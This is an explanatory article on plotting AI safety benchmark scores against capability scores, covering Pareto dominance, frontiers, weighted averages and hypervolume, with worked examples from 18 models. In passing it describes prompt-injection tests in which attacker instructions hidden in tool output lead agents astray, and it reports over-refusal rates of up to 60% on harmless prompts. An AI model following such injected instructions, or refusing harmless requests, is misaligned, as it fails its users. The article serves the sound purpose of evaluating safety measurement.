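# Pareto plots of safety scores against general capability

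## Safety scores, capability scores and the plot that joins them

Developers, government institutes and academic groups measure the safety of AI models largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety benchmark might measure the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, while a capability benchmark might measure how many science questions it answers correctly. A plot of safety against capability shows each model as a point, with its capability score on the horizontal axis and its safety score on the vertical axis. The models that no other model beats on both scores form the Pareto frontier.

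People plot safety scores against general capability because they can't tell from a safety score alone why it rose. It may have risen because of effective safety work, because the model became more capable in general, or because the model lost so much ability that it can no longer carry out the harmful tasks in the test.

### Safety scores

A safety score is a benchmark result on which a higher number means a safer model. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed several safety scores for up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, including scores on InjecAgent and AgentHarm. InjecAgent tests agents, which are models that act through tools such as an e-mail client. Each test places an attacker's instruction in the text that a tool returns, and the attack succeeds if the model follows it. The safety score is one minus the attack success rate, so GPT-4.1, which scored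 0.87, followed the attacker's instruction in 13% of the tests. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks with several steps. A grader measures the fraction of each task's criteria that the agent met, and the safety score is one minus the average fraction.

The details of these formulas change what the height of a point means. Refusals do not enter the AgentHarm score directly, so an agent that attempts something harmful and fails counts as safe. Among the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues have results on all three of their main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89. It is also the second weakest of the 18 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 30% where blind guessing would get 25%. Its safety score may reflect both caution and incompetence, and does not separate them. The InjecAgent score covers only the answers that the scorer could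 read, which for one model made up just 38.7% of the items.

Some scoring rules reward a model that has no skill. In R-Judge, a third benchmark in the same study, a model labels recorded agent sessions as safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, gives credit for catching unsafe sessions but no explicit credit for recognising safe ones. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

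Safety scores also need to come from a common test before they can be plotted on the same axis. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which depends on the threat model (which attacks occur, and how often) and on the definition of a successful attack. If one laboratory reports 5% under mild attacks and another reports 15% under strong ones, those rates alone don't show whose model is safer.

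### Capability scores

The simplest capability score is the result on one benchmark, often GPQA. Every benchmark has quirks, so many researchers combine several. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores on GPQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, to the same mean and spread, then averaged the two.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used 12 benchmarks and let the data choose the weights. They started from a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then looked for the set of weights (a vector of length 1) that spreads the models out as widely as possible when it turns each row into a single number. Statisticians call this vector the first principal component. The capability score of model i is its row multiplied by those weights:

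capability score of i = B(i,1)·w(1) + B(i,2)·w(2) + … + B(i,12)·w(12)

Among 26 chat models, the capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the whole table. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. Zero is the average of the models in the table, so a score is meaningful only relative to that group.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is better suited to a changing field and combines many benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical model, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This allows comparisons between old and new models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to become too easy.

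The evidence so far mostly supports summarizing general ability in one number. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The median correlation was 0.73, and it was nearly as high between benchmarks of different categories (0.68) as within a category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component in the data, a second of borderline significance, and nothing else distinguishable from noise.

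*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps in a benchmark score, or in Epoch's index, need not be equal steps in capability, just as the gap in intelligence between IQ 85 and 100 need not match the gap between 115 and 130. This seems right, so a reader can trust the order of two models along the capability axis more than the distance between them.

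### Orienting the axes

Higher should mean better on both axes, but published results often run the other way. Attack success rates fall as models get safer. So does the Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, which averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Subtracting such a score from its maximum reverses its direction. Ren and colleagues did this when they replaced the proportion of successful attacks with the proportion of failed ones.

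If attack success rates are not flipped so that higher means safer, readers can draw wrong conclusions from the plot. For example, hypothetical model P has a capability score of 60 and an attack success rate of 30%, while model Q has a capability score of 80 and an attack success rate of 10%. Someone who plots the raw rates and reads higher as better would see a trade-off, with P ahead on safety and Q ahead on capability. Subtracting each rate from 100 gives safety scores of 70 for P and 90 for Q, so Q is better on both axes.

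Which end of a safety axis counts as safer is sometimes a matter of judgement. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that models with high scores for refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A model that refused everything would sit at the top of a plot with refusal on the vertical axis. A model that over-refuses might also score well on the capability axis, if the capability benchmark contains only exam questions that it has no reason to refuse.

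### Why a higher safety score is ambiguous

Suppose a developer's old model has a safety score of 90 at capability 60, and its new model has 94 at capability 80. The developer credits the four-point gain to its new safety training, but some or all of it could have come from the increase in capability. Distinguishing these explanations requires a third point on the plot, for the new model with the old safety training.

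If that third point lies at safety 94 and capability 80, the new training had no effect, and the safety gain came with whatever made the model more capable. If it lies at safety 86 and capability 80, the extra capability made the model easier to misuse, and the new training added eight points of safety, twice what the announcement claims. If it lies at safety 91 and capability 88, the new training raised safety by three points and lowered capability by eight. A developer could also have reached safety 94 by damaging the old model until its capability fell to 40, and a table of safety scores alone would show the same four-point gain.

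This ambiguity matters little to a customer choosing between the two released models, because the new one is better on both scores. In the terminology of these plots, it *dominates* the old one. The ambiguity does matter to anyone who wants to know whether the safety research worked, or whether the next, even more capable model will be safer too.

### How closely safety scores track capability

The worry would be unfounded if safety benchmarks had little to do with capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how closely the two are related. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then computed its rank correlation with the capability score across their 26 chat models. They report correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787.

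| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP jailbreaks | resisting prompts written by an attacking model | −42.8% |
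| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Developers used MT-Bench to measure alignment with human preferences, but its scores tracked general capability about as closely as scores on GPQA, a science exam. GPQA had a 77.7% correlation with the capability score, though it was not among the 12 benchmarks used to compute that score. Ren and colleagues call presenting such capability gains as progress on safety "safetywashing", and they judged around half of the benchmarks they examined to be open to it.

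The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across the chat models, it correlated at 95.5% with plain accuracy when measured by the Brier score, but at 20.1% when measured by root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score contains a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so across models of different ability it mostly measures accuracy.

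These results cover chat models from early 2024, few of them large. Later work supports the general concern but adds complications. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and dropped eight of the benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, meaning that more capable models did worse. The findings held separately for the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 from after it. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly with one another. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, because a concept such as bias may have several independent parts. Two reasonable choices of vertical axis for a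 plot can therefore put the same models in quite different orders.

Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between safety and capability can depend on which score is taken from a benchmark. On R-Judge, a model's average accuracy across safe and unsafe sessions correlated at +0.71 with MMLU, while its accuracy on the safe sessions alone correlated at only +0.16. The correlations for their other safety measures were not consistently positive or negative. Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios correlated with capability at −0.44 among 21 models and at −0.16 when the group was enlarged to 40. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated at +0.08 among 21 models and at +0.34 among 41. The uncertainty intervals for both changes include zero, so the changes may only reflect which models were included. There is no general correlation between "safety" and capability, and each benchmark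 needs its own check on current models.

### Judging research by the balance

The idea behind the plots predates these measurements. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that researchers judge safety work by its effect on the balance between safety and general capability. They argued that greater intelligence can help a model avoid mistakes but can also help it do damage, so a method that raises a safety metric by making the model smarter has an unclear effect on overall risk. They call such a capability gain a capabilities externality.

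Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three models in a diagram. Model A is the starting point, Model B has a higher safety score and the same capability, and Model C is higher on both. They prefer B as a result of safety research, because C's safety gain may be no more than ordinary progress would have produced. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it changes some standard correlate of capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. They try this on anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs. Ordinary image models get better at it as their accuracy rises, but some methods improve it with little change in accuracy.

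They also speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but it would be a mistake to actually divide the two scores instead of plotting them. In the invented example, the ratio falls from 90/60 = 1.5 to 94/80 = 1.175 although the new model is better on both counts. A ratio also makes no sense when capability scores can go below zero, as those of Ren and colleagues do.

One objection is that some long-term safety problems can only be studied with more capable models, so safety researchers should help build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without more capable models, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. *Safetywashing*, which they co-wrote with Ren and others, raises a more practical doubt. Norms such as holding the model constant when comparing safety methods have tended to erode once a benchmark becomes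 popular, so the paper favors benchmarks that control for capability by design. The same doubt applies to Pareto plots, which depend on researchers reporting capability scores alongside safety scores.

### Three kinds of points

In many published plots, each point is a different released model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, plots models' robustness to attacks against their GPQA scores. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and the Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies invest in their defences. However, released models also differ in size, data and training, so the chart alone cannot establish the cause.

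A plot can also show one model before and after an intervention, with an arrow joining the two points, like the step from A to B. Because everything else stays fixed, the arrow shows how the intervention changed the model's safety and capability scores.

Finally, the points can show one intervention at several settings. Most safety measures have an adjustable strength, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. A strict threshold might score 98 on safety and 70 on capability, while a lenient one might score 91 and 79, and the thresholds between them would form a curve. An arrow from before to after the intervention ends at one point on that curve, so a method can seem to reduce capability more than others do only because somebody tested it at a strict setting.

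## When one model dominates another

In the invented example, the new model dominates the old one, so a customer can choose it without deciding how much capability a point of safety is worth. Many other comparisons remain open because neither model dominates the other.

### Definitions

Model A dominates model B if A is at least as good as B on every score and better on at least one. With c as the capability score and s as the safety score, this means c(A) ≥ c(B) and s(A) ≥ s(B), with at least one inequality strict. A *strictly* dominates B if A is better on both scores. Game theorists call the first relation weak dominance, and "Pareto dominance" without an adjective refers to this weak form. In *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), one strategy weakly dominates another if its payoff is never lower and sometimes higher.

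Two models are incomparable if each is better than the other on one score. The frontier is the set of models that no other model under consideration dominates. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls a model weakly efficient if no other model *strictly* dominates it. The set of weakly efficient models is slightly larger than the frontier, and the two differ only where scores tie. For example, a model with the same safety score as a frontier model but less capability can be weakly efficient, though it is not on the frontier.

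### Eighteen models

Wang and colleagues list AgentHarm safety scores and provider-reported GPQA accuracy for 18 models. The last two columns below are not in their paper but can be counted from the first two.

| Model | GPQA (%) | AgentHarm safety | Models it dominates | Models that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 0.77 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.3 | 0.62 | 11 | 1 |
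| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 0.60 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0 | 0.51 | 7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 0.61 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 0.47 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 0.42 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0 | 0.39 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 49.1 | 0.60 | 4 | 4 |
| Nova-Pro | 46.9 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7 | 0.78 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large | 44.0 | 0.24 | 1 | 11 |
| Nova-Lite | 42.0 | 0.76 | 3 | 2 |
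| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 0.31 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 33.3 | 0.81 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 33.2 | 0.24 | 0 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.0 | 0.35 | 0 | 14 |

A model is on the frontier if it has a higher safety score than every more capable model. o3-mini, the most capable model, scores 0.77, and none of the next nine models reaches that score. The next three frontier models, in order of decreasing capability, are Llama-3.1-70B at 0.78, Claude-3-Haiku at 0.81 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.89. o3-mini dominates the other 14 models.

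The 18 models form 153 pairs. One model dominates the other in 85 of them, and the remaining 68 pairs are incomparable. Some incomparable pairs are still easy to choose between. For example, o3-mini is 30.5 percentage points ahead of Llama-3.1-70B on GPQA and 0.01 behind on safety, and most buyers would take o3-mini. Dominance does not rank the two, because ranking them would require an assumption about how much 0.01 of safety is worth.

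GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5-72B both have a safety score of 0.60, so GPT-4.1 dominates Qwen-2.5-72B weakly but not strictly. If Qwen's unrounded score is slightly higher, however, the two are incomparable. Other entries in the table depend on equally small gaps, which measurement noise could reverse. Claude-3-Haiku dominates Mixtral-8x22B only because it scores a tenth of a point higher on GPQA, and o3-mini dominates Nova-Lite only because its safety score is 0.01 higher.

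### What rescaling an axis changes

Rescaling the safety scores doesn't change which models dominate others, or which are on the frontier, as long as the scores stay in the same order. Dominance depends only on how models compare on each axis separately. Fill and Sun (2024) note in *On the probability of a Pareto record* that this holds for any number of axes. Similarly, an analyst would find the same four frontier models by plotting GPQA accuracy, its logarithm or each model's rank among the 18.

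Distances between models on the plot are less robust than dominance because they depend on the scale used for safety. If a test measures safety as s, the fraction of attacks that fail, and four models score 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, the step from 0.90 to 0.95 is a fifth as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.75. If the same results are expressed as the average number of attacks per successful attack, which is 1/(1 − s), the scores become 2, 4, 10 and 20, and the step from 10 to 20 is five times as large as the step from 2 to 4. Both scales are reasonable. Slopes also depend on the scale, so a claim that one method gives up less capability per unit of safety than another may be true on one scale and false on the other.

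The rescaling has to treat each axis separately and keep different scores distinct. Rounding breaks the second condition. To one decimal place, o3-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude-3-Haiku all have a safety score of 0.8, so o3-mini dominates the other two just by having a higher GPQA score, and the frontier shrinks to o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

Rescaling can also matter if mixtures of models count as options. An operator could send each request at random to one of two models, and the average scores would lie on the straight line between their points (the mixing line). An even split between o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B gives 53.8% on GPQA and 0.83 on safety. This beats Llama-3.1-70B and Claude-3-Haiku on both scores, so only the two models in the mixture would remain on the frontier.

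*The comparative statics of dominance* (2025) uses this more demanding standard, under which an option is undominated only if no mixture dominates it. A concave rescaling of each axis, which compresses gaps at the high end relative to gaps at the low end, can add options to the undominated set but never remove any. A convex rescaling has the opposite effect. For example, three hypothetical models might have capability scores of 20, 50 and 80 and safety scores of 90, 62 and 40. An even mixture of the outer two has capability 50 and safety 65, so it dominates the middle model. If the analyst takes the square root of every capability score before averaging, the mixture that matches the middle model's capability has a safety score of about 61, so the middle model is undominated.

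An argument from mixtures requires axes on which averages are meaningful. Ranks don't meet this requirement, but the share of questions answered correctly does, because sending half the questions to each of two models produces the average of their accuracies.

### The case for the dominating model

Suppose a buyer prefers the safer of two equally capable models, and the more capable of two equally safe ones. They should prefer A to B whenever A dominates B, because switching from B to A improves at least one score and worsens neither. This holds whether they care mainly about safety or capability, so choosing between A and B doesn't require deciding how much capability a given gain in safety is worth.

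Choosing a model because it dominates another rests on three premises, each of which can be false: that more capability is an advantage, that the scores measure what people take them to measure, and that nothing outside the two scores matters to the choice.

### More capability can mean more harm

A safety score usually measures how often safeguards fail, or how much of a harmful task a model completes. It does not measure how much damage follows. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that intelligence can help a model do damage, so the more capable of two models may do more harm each time its safeguards fail.

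A model that dominates another can still do more harm if the tasks it completes are more damaging, and the smaller the safety gap, the less extra damage this takes. On AgentHarm, o3-mini met an average of 23% of the criteria for a harmful task, and Nova-Lite, which it dominates, met 24%. If expected harm is the fraction completed multiplied by the damage a completed task would do, o3-mini's tasks need to be only 5% more damaging for it to do more harm than Nova-Lite. They would have to be more than three times as damaging for it to do more harm than Mistral-Large, which met 76% of the criteria.

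Which models dominate others depends heavily on the premise that more capability is better. Someone who saw capability purely as a hazard would flip the horizontal axis. Llama-3.1-8B would then dominate 16 of the other 17 models, all except Mistral-Nemo, and o3-mini would dominate none.

One reply is that damage belongs in the safety score. If evaluators weighted each failure by its severity, the capability axis could represent usefulness alone, and few people would object to a more useful model. AgentHarm already does this in part by scoring partly completed tasks. But the version that Wang and colleagues ran has only 44 harmful behaviours, and a model may be able to do damage that they don't cover. The reply therefore works for ordinary purchases, where the test's tasks resemble the misuse the buyer fears, but it is weaker for a developer deciding whether to release a model whose most dangerous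 abilities the test does not cover.

### A safety score can reward failure

Because AgentHarm counts failed attempts at harm as safe, the second premise is partly false, and weak models gain from the error.

A model can score well on safety because it is too incapable to complete harmful tasks, but this weakens a finding of dominance less than one might expect. A dominating model is by definition at least as capable as the one it dominates, so incompetence should have helped its safety score less. o3-mini scored higher on safety than 14 less capable models, although they were more likely to score well by failing. Incompetence could still explain why the other three models are on the Pareto frontier. Llama-3.1-70B, Claude-3-Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B are there because their AgentHarm scores are slightly or clearly above o3-mini's, and all three are much weaker on GPQA.

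This defence of o3-mini assumes that GPQA accuracy reflects skill at the tasks in AgentHarm, but a model can have broad knowledge and still use tools poorly. Wang and colleagues compared their combined GPQA and MMLU score with success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, which tests agents in multi-turn conversations. The rank correlation was 0.60 across 20 models, so knowledge predicts this kind of skill fairly well but far from perfectly.

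To check how much of the AgentHarm score comes from refusal, a second grading model read the same sessions and judged how often each agent refused. Across 19 models, this refusal rate correlated at 0.69 with the safety score. Models with high safety scores therefore tend to refuse more often, though some may have scored high only because they failed at the tasks.

Some safety tests reward ability, as R-Judge does when the score is average accuracy. If a capable model dominates a weak one on GPQA and R-Judge accuracy, both of its higher scores may reflect only its capability.

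### A third score can undo dominance

If model A dominates model B on two scores but B is better on a third, neither model dominates the other on all three. Other results from Wang and colleagues show that how often this happens depends on the third score.

The biggest change comes from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look unsafe. Claude-3-Haiku refused 60% of them and o3-mini refused 30%, while no other tested model refused more than 15%. With over-refusal as a third score, o3-mini no longer dominates any of those other models.

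Robustness on InjecAgent, the test that hides an attacker's instructions in tool outputs, has a milder effect. o3-mini still dominates nine of its 14 models, but Nova-Lite, Qwen-2.5-72B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini resist the attacks slightly better, so the frontier grows from four models to eight. The published score leaves out answers that the scorer could not read. The frontier would have five models if all of those answers counted as successful attacks, and ten if they all counted as safe. o3-mini's score does not change in either case, because all 300 of its answers were readable.

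Adding R-Judge specificity to the comparison preserves all 14 cases of dominance, because o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe sessions, the highest share of the 18 models. Adding R-Judge's balanced accuracy instead, which averages performance on safe and unsafe sessions, brings Nova-Lite, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 onto the frontier, for a total of seven models.

The objection that another score matters carries weight when the critic can name that score, show that the dominated model does better on it, and explain why this buyer should care. It isn't sufficient to say that price, speed or privacy might matter, because with enough axes almost every model is better than every other at something. Over-refusal meets these conditions for a company that answers questions from the public. For a company that uses a model only to sort its own invoices, over-refusal and an attacker's hidden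 instructions may not matter much, and o3-mini's lead on the original two scores could be enough.

### Why a place on the frontier is weak evidence

If one model dominates another, it is at least as good on everything plotted. A model's place on the frontier shows only that no other model in the set dominates it, so a model can be on the frontier without being good.

Unless there is a tie, the most capable model and the safest model are both on the frontier, no matter how poorly each scores on the other measure. For example, a program that refused every request would complete no harmful tasks and answer no science questions, so it would score 1.00 on safety and 0 on GPQA. It would be on the frontier because no model in the table scores above 0.89 on safety.

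Combining this program with o3-mini would produce a system that beats some of the frontier models on both scores. If o3-mini refused a random 53% of all requests, harmful or not, its safety score would rise to 0.89, marginally above Llama-3.1-8B's, and its GPQA accuracy would fall to 36%, still about six points ahead. Refusing 20% at random would be enough to beat Claude-3-Haiku on both scores, and refusing 5% would be enough to beat Llama-3.1-70B. Nobody would want to deploy such a system, and an attacker could get around it by asking again, so being on the frontier means little for a model that scores worse than it on both axes.

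Whether a model is on the frontier also depends on which other models are in the set. Gemini-2.5-Flash dominates 11 models but is off the frontier because of o3-mini alone, while Llama-3.1-8B is on the frontier and dominates only Mistral-Nemo. Without o3-mini, both Gemini-2.5-Flash and Nova-Pro would be on the frontier. Wang and colleagues studied 22 models, but four, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, are missing from the table because they lacked valid results on at least one benchmark. Any of these four could have pushed other models off the frontier with good enough results.

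### How many frontier models to expect by chance

Even meaningless scores produce a frontier. Suppose that n models receive capability and safety scores that have nothing to do with each other, and that no two scores tie. List the models from most to least capable, as in the table. The kth model on the list is on the frontier exactly when it is the safest of the first k. Each of those k models is equally likely to be the safest, so the chance is 1/k. Adding the chances for all n models gives the expected size of the frontier on two axes:

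E₂(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

If safety and capability scores were unrelated, about 3.5 of the 18 models would be on the Pareto frontier on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The table has four models on the frontier, which is close to that average.

The same reasoning works with a third independent score. The kth model on the list is now on the frontier exactly when none of the k − 1 more capable models dominates it on the other two scores. On average E₂(k) of the first k models are undominated on those two scores, and each of the k is equally likely to be among them, so the chance is E₂(k)/k. The expected size of the frontier on three axes is therefore:

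E₃(n) = E₂(1)/1 + E₂(2)/2 + … + E₂(n)/n

For 18 models this is about 6.9, not far below the eight that result from adding InjecAgent. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give an equivalent rule that adds one axis at a time and works for any number of axes. For 18 models, it gives about 10.3 undominated models on four axes and 13.1 on five. The shape of each score's distribution doesn't matter as long as there are no ties, because rescaling an axis doesn't change which models are undominated.

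Dominance becomes rare as the number of scores grows. The chance that one given model beats another on all of d independent scores is 1 in 2^d. With nine scores this is 1 in 512, and 18 models form 306 ordered pairs, so the expected number of pairs in which the first model dominates the second is 306/512, or about 0.6. Ilienko and Jin (2026) show in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that, for large numbers of models, dominated models become rare once the number of scores exceeds about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of models, which for 18 models would be between eight and nine. A developer's report that its model is "on the Pareto frontier" of nine benchmarks is therefore almost uninformative, unless the benchmarks are closely related.

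The most capable model in any set dominates every model that is less safe than it is. If safety were unrelated to capability, that model would be equally likely to have any of the 18 safety ranks, so it would dominate at least 14 others with a probability of 4/18, or 22%. The fact that o3-mini dominates 14 models is therefore poor evidence that capability and safety go together. This does not weaken the case for buying o3-mini, which did have the better scores.

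Real scores are rarely independent. Fill and Sun show that the expected number of undominated models can lie anywhere from one to all n, depending on how the scores are related. If the two scores rank the models identically, only the top model is undominated. If every gain in capability comes with a loss of safety, every model is undominated. Between these extremes, scores that rise together should produce fewer undominated models than independent scores, and scores that move in opposite directions should produce more. Fill and Sun prove this for two models under standard definitions of positive and negative association, but for more than two they had to create special definitions of both kinds of dependence.

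Among the 18 models, one model dominates the other in 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected if the two scores were unrelated. Many more of the models would be on the frontier if the safety benchmark were one that capable models tend to do badly on, such as WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for weapons. These would include models whose developers had done no safety work.

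## Weighted averages, areas and floors as alternatives to a frontier

A frontier narrows the choice of models but often leaves more than one. Among the 18 models in the AgentHarm and GPQA table, four are on the frontier, and dominance leaves 68 of the 153 pairs unranked. But a buyer has to pick one model, and a leaderboard has to list models in order. A scalar score, which combines several scores into one number, provides that order.

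Automated searches also need a way to rank candidates. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the program that builds a language model's prompts and reads its answers. A new version replaced the current best only if it raised a single score, equal to accuracy plus safety minus one percentage point for every 1,000 tokens (word fragments) processed. A typical rewrite improves one score and worsens another, so a rule based on dominance often could not have ranked the two versions. The sum was used only for ranking, and the agent could still read the three scores separately.

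A buyer who doesn't state weights still implies some by choosing a model. Someone who picks o3-mini over Llama-3.1-8B gives up 0.12 of safety for 46.8 points of GPQA accuracy, so they must value 0.01 of safety at less than 3.9 points of accuracy. Writing the weights down at least lets other people dispute them.

### Weighted averages

The most common scalar score is a weighted average. With safety and GPQA accuracy both on a scale from 0 to 1, and a weight w on safety, it is:

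score = w × safety + (1 − w) × accuracy

If both weights are positive, a model that dominates another always has the higher weighted average. The weighted average also ranks pairs in which neither model dominates.

With equal weights, o3-mini comes first at 0.771 and Gemini-2.5-Flash second at 0.652. Llama-3.1-8B is seventh and Claude-3-Haiku tenth, although both are on the frontier and Gemini-2.5-Flash is not. As w rises, o3-mini stays first until its score equals that of Llama-3.1-8B:

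0.77w + 0.772(1 − w) = 0.89w + 0.304(1 − w)

The two models tie when safety has a weight of w = 0.796. Below that weight o3-mini has the highest score of the 18 models, and above it Llama-3.1-8B does. This is more useful than a ranking at one chosen weight, because a buyer only has to decide whether safety deserves more or less than about 80% of the total.

The 80% depends on the scales of the two axes. If an analyst first rescales each axis so that the lowest of the 18 models scores 0 and the highest scores 1, as many leaderboards do, the switch happens at a weight of 84%. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because they give more influence to whichever score varies more among the models.

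### Frontier models that no weights select

Llama-3.1-70B and Claude-3-Haiku never have the highest weighted average, whatever the weights, because each sits in a dent between two other models on the plot. Points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. If this line moves in from the top right without turning, the first model it touches has the highest average. Changing the weights tilts the line, so it may touch a different model first, but it always reaches one of the two neighbors before it reaches a model in a dent.

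A weighted sum can only select points on the edge of the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard terms, calling a frontier point "supported" if some weighted sum selects it and "unsupported" if none does.

The upper right edge of the hull for the 18 models is the line from o3-mini to Llama-3.1-8B. At Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy, that line is at a safety score of 0.85, but the model scores 0.78. At Claude-3-Haiku's accuracy, the line is at 0.88, but the model scores 0.81. Both models score about 0.07 too low to be selected.

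In this table the omission does little harm, since few buyers would want either model over o3-mini. It can do more when the models are further apart, as with three invented models whose capability and safety scores are (0.9, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.9). Whatever the weights, the middle model averages 0.45 and one of the other two averages at least 0.5, so the middle model never ranks first, even though it is the only one without a very low score. Developers face the same problem in training when they add up several rewards with fixed weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) varies the weights during training for this reason.

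Some formulas can select any model on the frontier. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) scores each option by its largest weighted cost instead of the sum of its weighted costs. For the 18 models, the costs could be the shortfalls from perfect scores, with the safety shortfall multiplied by 2.5. The larger cost is 0.575 for o3-mini and 0.55 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the formula selects Llama-3.1-70B. The buyer gives up 30.5 points of GPQA accuracy for 0.01 of safety, so a formula isn't better just because it can reach the whole frontier.

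### What mixing achieves

Each point on the hull's edge between o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B gives the average scores from splitting requests between the two models in some proportion. For example, sending a third of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and the rest to o3-mini gives an average safety score of 0.81, the same as Claude-3-Haiku's, and 61.6% on GPQA, compared with Claude-3-Haiku's 33.3%.

The hull matters to weighted averages because of a known result for finite sets, which *The comparative statics of dominance* restates. No mixture dominates an option exactly when some set of strictly positive weights makes that option the best. The models that no weights select are therefore those that a mixture beats or, in borderline cases, ties with.

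But the mixture has these scores only on average, because each request goes to one model or the other. A person who submits the same harmful task three times has a 26/27 (96%) chance of reaching o3-mini at least once, and can keep whichever result is most useful. Against someone that persistent, the mixture is about as unsafe as o3-mini, or less safe if Llama-3.1-8B completes some tasks that o3-mini refuses. An honest user with a hard question also has a one in three chance of getting the weaker model. For an operator who worries about the worst case, the mixing line is not really attainable.

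Choosing between models case by case can give better results than switching between them at random. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, tested this on 3,552 prompts, each with two candidate replies, the more helpful of which was less safe. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for helpfulness alone. If it scored one reply much higher, the system used that reply, and otherwise a "guardian" picked the safer one. At every setting, the average result was better than the straight line that random switching produces. The guardian was a rule that used human labels of how harmful each reply was. A deployed system would not have these labels, so a real guardian would probably gain less.

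### The area under the frontier

A weighted average ranks single models, while the *hypervolume* ranks sets, such as all the models of one company or all the settings of one method. With two axes, the hypervolume is the area of the region that the set dominates, bounded below and to the left by a chosen *reference point*, and with three axes it is a volume.

With the origin as the reference point, the frontier of the 18 models looks like a staircase, and its area is the sum of four strips:

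0.772 × 0.77 + 0.467 × 0.01 + 0.333 × 0.03 + 0.304 × 0.08 = 0.633

The first strip is o3-mini's rectangle. The area of each later strip is the next frontier model's accuracy multiplied by the safety it adds. o3-mini accounts for 0.594 of the total, and removing it from the table would reduce the area to 0.533.

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) explain why hypervolume is popular in *The Hypervolume Indicator*. If one set dominates another, its hypervolume is larger. The measure also rewards sets that are close to the true frontier and well spread along it. But they point out that any measure that ranks all sets must favour some arrangements of points over others. With hypervolume, much of that preference comes from the reference point.

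| Reference point (GPQA, safety) | All 18 models | o3-mini alone | Llama-3.1-8B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0 | 0.633 | 0.594 | 0.271 |
| 28.0%, 0.24: lowest scores in the table | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.016 |
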